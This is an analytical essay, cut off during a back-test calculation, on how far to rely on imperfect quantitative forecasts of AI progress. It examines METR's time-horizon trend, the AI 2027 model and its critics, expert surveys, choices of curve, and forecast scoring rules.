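# Whether to rely on imperfect quantitative forecasts of AI progress when nothing better exists

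## What is being forecast, and what it means to rely on a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. It can be a single date or a probability distribution over dates. Most people have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most or all cognitive work at human level. Laboratories, governments and individuals already consult these forecasts when they plan, although much of the underlying data covers only a few years and several of the numbers are guesses.

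In June 2025, a critic and a forecaster publicly debated whether people should rely on such forecasts. That April, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, had published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a computer model of how soon AI could take over the coding work of an AI company. A physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code and write-up, judged the model to be poor, and objected above all to people basing life decisions on it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, conceded a number of errors and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding them, but maintained that the model was the "least bad" one anybody had produced and challenged critics to do better. Both agreed that the forecast had faults, but they disagreed about how serious they were and whether a faulty forecast should influence a decision at all when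 every alternative is faulty too.

### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster chooses a curve, fits it to past measurements, and extends it to find the date at which it reaches some level of interest. In AI, the most discussed series of measurements is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

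David Rein, a METR researcher who helped devise the measure, described the procedure in a September 2025 interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR assembled tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anything from a few seconds to about ten hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of several files probably contains a password. A medium-length task is to write twenty or thirty lines of code that process a small data file, and one of the longest is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the numbers by which it represents words). People with relevant expertise attempt many of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person does not dominate the figure. For the other tasks, it only estimates the time. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each model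 does well on the short ones and worse on the long ones, and its 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with a four-hour horizon may well finish a four-hour task sooner than that.

Rein reported that the horizon had grown exponentially for five or six years, doubling about every seven months. To extrapolate is to assume that it goes on doing so:

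H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the horizon at the start, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time. Solving for t gives the time needed to reach any target horizon H*, which is t = d × log2(H*/H0). Going from 1 hour to 160 hours, roughly a working month, takes about 7.3 doublings, since log2(160) is about 7.3. At 207 days per doubling, close to Rein's seven months, that takes about 4.2 years. At 89 days, METR's figure for the period since 2024, it takes about 1.8 years. Rein roughly estimates that the horizon reached one hour in early 2025, so it would reach a working month in spring 2029 at the slower rate or towards the end of 2026 at the faster one, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two rates.

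A simulation model computes its forecast from explicit assumptions about what drives progress. The simpler version of the AI 2027 model is built around a trend extrapolation. The forecaster supplies the present horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which AI would count as a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of an AI company far faster and more cheaply than people do. The forecaster also supplies a probability that growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and an estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research. Most of these inputs are ranges. The computer draws one value from each range, calculates the date when the horizon passes the superhuman coder threshold, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. Other simulation models start from computing power. According to *Artificial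 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 compared projected computing resources with estimates of what the human brain uses, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

The inputs to an expert survey are the judgements of people who work in the field. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The survey can ask about the same milestone in two ways. Under the fixed-years framing, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by then. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they are given a probability and estimate the year. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift estimates by ten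 to fifteen years. The output is an aggregate distribution, which people usually quote by the year at which the probability reaches 50%. Surveys can also follow one group over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, draws on a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters who answer questions every month.

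Crowd forecasts and prediction markets are open to a wider public. Participants enter probabilities on a platform such as Metaculus, or stake money in a market, and earn a better score or a payout if they turn out to be right. The output is a running aggregate, which can move within days of a new model's release. The platform has to define AGI in advance so that someone can later decide who was right. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates earlier, because a definition narrow enough to check is usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind it. They report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

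### The event behind the date

Two forecasts from the same survey can be decades apart because they concern different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, when asked to assume that science continues without disruption. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, 2027 and 2037.

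The forecasts are 69 years apart, even though the two events are, on their face, nearly the same. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation presumably consists of tasks, so anyone who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2047 should expect full automation by then too. Sarma and colleagues, whose review was largely drafted by language models, explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the definition requires only that people could build such machines, whether or not any firm adopts them.

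The gap persisted in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the two medians were now 2042 and 2098, and AI Impacts could not explain the difference beyond suggesting that definitions and wording play some part. Anyone who quotes a single date from researchers for human-level AI has therefore chosen one of two answers 56 years apart.

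Many other forecasts do differ in whether they concern a capability or its deployment. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, forecasts capability and deployment separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives.

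Extrapolations also depend on their target, though less strongly. Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic disagreed about how long a horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half and Lifland chose ten years, both at 80% success. The table applies the plain formula above to these and two other targets, starting from one hour and assuming 160 working hours per month. It leaves out the AI 2027 model's other assumptions.

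| Target horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Years at 207 days per doubling | Years at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (160 hours) | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 months (240 hours) | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 year (1,920 hours) | 10.9 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 years (19,200 hours) | 14.2 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

Lifland's target is eighty times as long as Jurkovic's, yet it adds only about three and a half years to the wait at the slower pace and a year and a half at the faster one. Under exponential growth, each doubling of the target adds only one doubling time, so disagreements about the target change the forecast relatively little, but if the doubling time d is twice as long, the whole wait is twice as long.

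*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates a different quantity, the rate at which AI completes text-based work tasks to a minimally sufficient standard. Experienced workers judged AI output on thousands of these tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. A system could reach that level without being able to replace anyone's whole job. Because the quantities differ, the 2030 date does not conflict with 2034 or 2047, and averaging it with them would be a mistake.

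### Degrees of reliance

How good a forecast has to be depends heavily on how someone uses it. They can ignore it, believing and doing exactly what they would have if it had never been published, or they can rely on it in any of three ways.

The least demanding way to rely on a forecast is to use it to show that an outcome is possible. A planner then adds the outcome to the list of things to prepare for, and its exact probability hardly matters as long as it is not negligible. This is the main use that Sarma and colleagues recommend, and they compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A doubtful doubling time does little to weaken a forecast used this way. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the outcome requires something close to impossible. But a model with enough adjustable inputs can produce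 almost any date, so a simulation that arrives at 2027 proves very little unless its inputs are believable.

Giving a forecast some weight among other evidence asks more of it, since now the number matters. One simple way to do this is to average:

P = w × P_model + (1 − w) × P_other

Suppose a model implies a 30% chance of some milestone by a given year, while everything else a person knows suggests 5%. If they give the model a weight of one quarter, the combined probability is about 11%, and if they give it one half, it is 17.5%. Faults in the model are reasons to give it less weight, but not necessarily zero. Alexander reasons this way informally in Astral Codex Ten. He combines METR's trend with other benchmarks and his own impression that qualities that are harder to measure are improving about as fast. He then allows for the chance that AI research speeds itself up or stalls.

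The most demanding use of a forecast is to act on its median date, such as by planning a career or a budget around it. That requires the forecast to be narrow as well as correctly centred, and few timelines are narrow. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, but he gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. His figures therefore imply only a 50% chance that it arrives within that eighteen-year span.

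Much of the disagreement over AI 2027 comes from switching between these uses. The year in the title was not any author's median forecast. The two versions of Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still implied roughly a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He defended the conclusion that 2027 is a serious possibility, which can be true even if it is not the most likely year. But the possibility alone does not justify leaving a degree or spending one's savings because of the scenario. One commenter on the exchange similarly found the model a reasonable basis for not dismissing the outcome, but a much less defensible one for directing a large share of charitable spending towards AGI in 2027.

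But Lifland claimed more than possibility. He said that the model had the most prominent place in his overall view of timelines, which gives it a good deal of weight. titotal held that a model needs either a strong conceptual justification or a successful test against data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. They disagree about how large w should be, and showing that superhuman coders in 2027 are possible, or that they are improbable, would not settle that.

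## Which faults matter: measurement, curve and model

How much weight a faulty forecast should get depends on how far its faults move the predicted date. A tenfold error in one number may move the date by less than two years, while changing another number within a reasonable range may move it by two decades. METR's time horizon and the AI 2027 model have both kinds of fault, and critics have described them in enough detail to estimate how far many of them move the date.

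### How human times become a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work, such as completing one word of code, that take a person no more than thirty seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and outside contractors did most of the rest. In all, people made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had to rely on its researchers' estimates of how long a person would take.

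Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of twelve minutes, β is about 0.86. The curve gives that model a 64% chance on half-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks.

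Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line. For twelve frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, the line gives the 207-day doubling time, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR treats the human times in this calculation as if they were exact. Any errors in them carry over into h, and their effect on the line depends on their pattern.

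### Errors of level and errors of trend

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR found the contractors it timed mainly through its employees' professional network, and they produced only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. The contractors also lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. METR found that the engineers who maintain one of its code repositories resolved the same issues 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. In addition, about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data.

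Suppose Witkin is right that the human times are far too long. The damage then depends on whether they are too long by the same factor at every length. One formula covers both possibilities:

t_true = c × t_measured^k

If k is 1, only c matters, and it multiplies all times by the same factor. If c is one tenth, every horizon is a tenth of its published value. The line on METR's plot drops but keeps its slope, and AI reaches any given horizon log2(10) (about 3.3) doublings later than expected. That is a delay of about 23 months at 207 days per doubling, or less than 10 months at 89 days. If k is not 1, the slope changes as well, and a measured doubling time of d means a true doubling time of d/k.

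An invented example shows how much worse the second case can be. Suppose the measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 8 over some period, but correct times would have put it at 0.5 hours and then 0.8, so the measurements were too high by factors of two and ten. The measured horizon doubled three times, while the true one grew by a factor of 1.6, or 0.68 of a doubling. The true doubling time is therefore about 4.4 times as long, 916 days where METR would have reported 207. On the measured figures, AI would go from 8 hours to a working month in about two and a half years, whereas on the corrected figures it would start from 0.8 hours and need about nineteen years.

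METR argues that its trend holds even if its measured time horizons are all too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues maintain that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, AI agents will within a decade complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. Their example starts from a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8. Similarly, if maintainers were uniformly 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, using maintainers' times would delay the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by 16 to 28 months, at 207 days per doubling. That delay matters for a three-year plan but has little effect on a claim about the next decade.

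Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed its limits in a January 2026 note for METR, and many of them also belong here. For instance, averaging the human times arithmetically would have lengthened them by about 25%. Even the statistical uncertainty about a single model matters less than it seems to. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true horizon were at either end of that interval and the slope were unaffected, a date extrapolated from that model would move by roughly 10 to 14 months at the slower pace.

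Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. He expects that a proper random sample of engineers would include more specialists, who would save more time on long tasks than on short ones because short tasks can hardly get any shorter. That would make k less than 1 and the true growth slower. Public solutions would also distort the results unevenly, because they help on some tasks and not on others. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older models had, part of the measured growth comes from memorisation. Witkin does not estimate the size of either effect.

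Kwa and colleagues ran into an error that distorts the trend when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Its annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on these tasks, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, it rose about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench.

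METR then timed contractors on six of the issues. Those in the "under 15 minutes" group took about 33 minutes on average, though the analysis had assumed 3.9. Those in the "1 to 4 hours" group took 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The contractors' times for the two groups are therefore only two doublings apart, rather than the nearly five the analysis assumed. That difference is enough to explain why the horizon seemed to grow twice as fast. Six tasks are too few to correct a trend, but the results show that Witkin's worry matters in practice.

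On METR's own tasks, however, several known distortions go against his prediction. In tasks of five to fifteen minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit answers. This overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and METR discarded the failures, which probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Correcting either problem would push k above 1 and shorten the doubling time.

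The maintainer comparison is limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Maintainers were 14 to 19 times faster on the three issues that took them five minutes, and about 5.5 times faster on the one that took them twenty. Witkin may still be right about tasks of many hours, for which METR made no such comparison.

Kwa observes in the METR note that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR has overstated the longest tasks by five times as much as the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true span is about 11 doublings, and the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 250. The error in the invented example did far more harm because it fell within a span of three doublings.

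The recent acceleration is more sensitive to errors in the human times. From GPT-4o to OpenAI's o3, the horizon rose from about 9 minutes to about 110, which is 3.6 doublings. If the human times for the longer tasks are twice as long as they should be, the true growth was 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time for that period was nearly 40% longer than it looks. Measured human times are also scarcest for these tasks. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

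METR has since enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists as 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 short ones. Some tasks still lack measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the tasks, compared with about 12% in the original suite. A statistician who works with METR wrote in an online comment that only something like five of the thirty longest tasks had human times. The statistician also recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

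The 207-day doubling time is a more secure basis for extrapolation than the 89-day one. It comes from a series long enough that sizeable errors in the human times would change it little. The 89-day figure depends much more on the long tasks, for which METR's human times are mostly guesses.

### Whether task length is the right scale

Adam Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that the difficulty of tasks is not, in general, a function of how long they take, an objection that more accurate timing would not remove. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to say that Amundsen's task was three-fifths as hard. Scholl also objects that every task in METR's suite has a precise specification and an automatic check. AI companies can train models on such tasks, so models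 will tend to be unusually good at them. Many important problems are hard partly because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like, and Scholl doubts that extrapolating from METR's tasks can predict when models will solve them.

If Scholl is right, the horizon could be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do original research. The usual reply is that a measure can predict well without a theory behind it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clarity of the trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. One reader replied to Scholl similarly by comparing the trend to the scaling laws that relate a language model's error to its size, which have proved useful even though nobody derived them from first principles. But Scholl can accept that the trend is real and still doubt that it extends to different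 kinds of tasks.

METR has tested part of that doubt. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on sixteen features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource or an environment that changes while the agent works. Each extra feature lowered success on HCAST tasks by about 8 percentage points, compared with what task length alone would predict. In the results Witkin reproduces, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which he thinks METR should have made its headline.

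But the messier half improved about as fast as the other. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. So within the suite, messiness behaves like an error in the level of performance rather than in its rate of improvement. However, the suite's tasks were not very messy. The average task had 3.2 of the sixteen features and none had more than eight, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

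According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If these shorter horizons also double every 207 days, AI will reach any given horizon three to four years later than in software. Horizons are unreliable in fields where the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI succeeds, because the logistic curve is then nearly flat and a small change in the data can move its 50% point a long way. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found little correlation across a wide range of work tasks.

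Even in software, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. When Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

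The bend has little effect on the historical trend, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled points lay almost exactly on METR's published horizons. The bend matters more for forecasts, because METR's tasks stop at about thirty hours. Anyone who forecasts a one-month horizon is assuming that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate beyond the measured range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why it should. Models would reach that horizon sooner if difficulty levelled off again for a stretch, and later if it rose more steeply.

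We also could not tell from a long horizon how much work people could hand over to an AI. Some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's task suite is too small to measure rates that high. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. He also notes that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months require collaboration. An extrapolation to a three-year horizon therefore does not show whether the AI could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback throughout.

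### The choice of curve

The argument so far assumes that the horizon grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fitted very well (R² of at least 0.96) with only two parameters. They thought that, with twelve models to fit, a more flexible curve would be more likely to follow noise than to predict better. They also acknowledged that the choice could fail in two ways. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot rule out a later plateau. And an AGI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

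In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian version of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. His model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He tried four versions, each with a different path for AI ability over time. Ability rises steadily in the linear version, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. It accelerates in the quadratic version, can speed up or slow down in the power-law version, and levels off in the saturating version.

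All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different dates for long horizons. The table lists his mean dates, with 95% intervals, for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
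| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice among the three paths that keep rising moves the date for a one-month horizon by ten months and the date for a 125-year horizon by 31 months. The curve matters more the further the target lies beyond the data. The saturating path fits the past as well as the others but almost never reaches either target. Someone who assigns it a 20% probability should therefore assign nearly 20% to AI never reaching a one-month horizon. Moss's analysis doesn't support 20% any more than 5%.

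Kwa objected that METR has results going back to 2019, and that Moss's more curved paths would fit the early ones badly. He guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores remained close together. He also found a kink in the series, which is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. It is therefore also unsettled whether to extrapolate from the whole series or only from the part after the kink.

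Moss also claims in his title that METR's 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude. He argues that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and that at 80% the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For the latest model in the data, he put the 80% horizon at about 5 minutes, while METR put it at 42. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got results about twice as high as METR's. The two models probably differ because Moss treated noise in the estimated task times as real variation in difficulty. Although this is a large disagreement about what AI can do now, switching between Moss's two definitions of 80% success moves the one-month date by only 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

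### The AI 2027 model

The AI 2027 timelines model estimates the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler, time-horizon method extrapolates METR's 80% horizon until it reaches each forecaster's threshold. The forecasters' preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will reach the top score they expect on RE-Bench, then adds the time AI would need to get from there to doing the real work of a company's programmers. Both methods allow for AI speeding up AI research.

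titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, spent most effort on the curve in the first method. The forecasters put roughly 40% of their probability on exponential growth and 40% on a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T(n) = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

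As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T0/α. The model's central values were 4.5 months for T0 and 10% for α, which gives 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the simulation starts, whatever its initial length.

The next table applies both curves to the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes and to one of 15 nanoseconds. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the other later steps.

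| Starting horizon | Target | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Under the superexponential curve, cutting the AI's starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays the forecast arrival date by only eight months. When a reader of the model tried that start in the full simulation, with all the inputs varying, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half the runs used other curves.

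Once this curve is chosen, METR's measurements thus hardly affect the date. titotal criticized the model for using exactly 15 minutes as the starting horizon, with no uncertainty, but called this a smallish problem. It is, since changing the starting horizon by a factor of two moves the date by at most 4.5 months, the length of one doubling. α matters far more. Starting from 15 minutes, the ten-year target is 51 months away if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 28 months away if each is 15% shorter. The original model fixed α at 10% with no range and little explanation, and Lifland's June 2025 update added a range.

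The case for superexponential growth was largely conceptual. The forecasters argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument. They also argued that progress had sped up since 2024, but a one-off boost or a move to a faster exponential would explain that equally well. Their third argument was that people need few extra skills to go from a one-week task to a one-year task. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which can learn short tasks from many tutorials but have far fewer examples of year-long projects.

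Lifland's best defence is that the argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seems likely to be much easier than going from one day to ten, though this is less clear for going from one week to ten. Some runs of the updated model therefore switch to superexponential growth only after a delay. This is a fair reason to include such a curve, and it agrees with METR's point about infinite horizons, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data didn't move his estimate of that date from his prior assumption. Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary. He estimated that, without built-in superexponential growth, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

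The second method had a different fault. The write-up presented a logistic curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. Instead, it drew the date of the top score from a range that the forecasters had set by judgement. Lifland defended the use of judgement because he favours adjusting a fit for whatever else one knows, but he agreed that the write-up should have explained it. He also accepted titotal's demonstration that these dates did not match the model's projection of time horizons, and thought it might be best to drop RE-Bench. The unused curve would not have changed the forecast, but it matters for how much weight the forecast gets, because readers could mistake the opinion of a few informed people for an extrapolation from benchmark scores.

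titotal's wider complaint was that the forecasters had done very little to test the model against past data. Lifland would have liked more testing, but did not think it feasible for a model that includes every factor he considers important. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely the calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in several places. A strict test would indeed exclude any allowance for AI speeding up its own development, since that has barely begun to show in the data. The trouble with relaxing it is that a forecaster can then choose several inputs freely. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned them towards his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to, and that so many free parameters are a reason to distrust the result. He also reported that the model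 had changed his mind and that of his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, who moved his own forecast back to 2028 largely because of it.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with one that forecasts an automated coder, an AI able to take over the coding work of an AI company. The new model has a parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. Kwa warns in the METR note that varying this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. If every one of METR's horizons turned out to be ten times too long, the resulting delay would be less than a tenth of those 22 years.

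## Accuracy: how forecasts are scored and how they have done

A forecast can turn out nearly right despite serious faults or miss badly despite careful work. Critics can look for faults in a model as soon as it appears, but they can't score its accuracy until they see what happens. By late 2026, enough has happened to score several forecasts covering a year or so, but none that extends as far as AGI.

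### Scoring rules

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better on both, and zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

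In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with what happened. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in a particular area, and it did so in all three cases.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating for... | Median probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
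|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The median forecasts scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time. They were on the correct side of 50% for two of the three questions, but lost more on the weapons question than they gained on the other two. Three related questions are far too few to judge any forecaster by.

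Both rules reward people for stating what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. If they state the probability p, they should expect a Brier score of

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 50% and 0.30 if they state 100%. Lower scores are better, and no other answer scores lower than 70%. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scoring by the absolute difference between probability and outcome rewards exaggeration. The expected score in this example would be 0.7 − 0.4p, where p is the stated probability, so the forecaster would do best to state 100%.

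The two rules differ most in how they treat small probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A planner who uses a forecast only to decide which outcomes to prepare for may prepare for an event at 10% but not at 1%, and the logarithmic score reflects that difference better.

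Checking calibration means collecting all the events to which a forecaster gave about 70%, counting how many happened, and doing the same at other probabilities. This takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer of ten independent 70% events happen about 15% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knows that 30% of such events happen will be well calibrated if they answer 30% to every question.

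Skill compares a forecast with a simple alternative:

Skill = 1 − (forecast error / reference error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one that is only as good as the reference has 0%, and a worse one has negative skill. On the three OpenAI questions, skill against a constant forecast of 50% is about −3% under either rule. The formula also works for forecasts of quantities, where the error is the distance between the predicted and actual values. The usual reference for these is a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat when the quantity is growing quickly.

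### A back-test of METR's trend

Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, so it is now possible to test it on models that came out afterwards. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's table of January 2026 gives it a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the trend predicts

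60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

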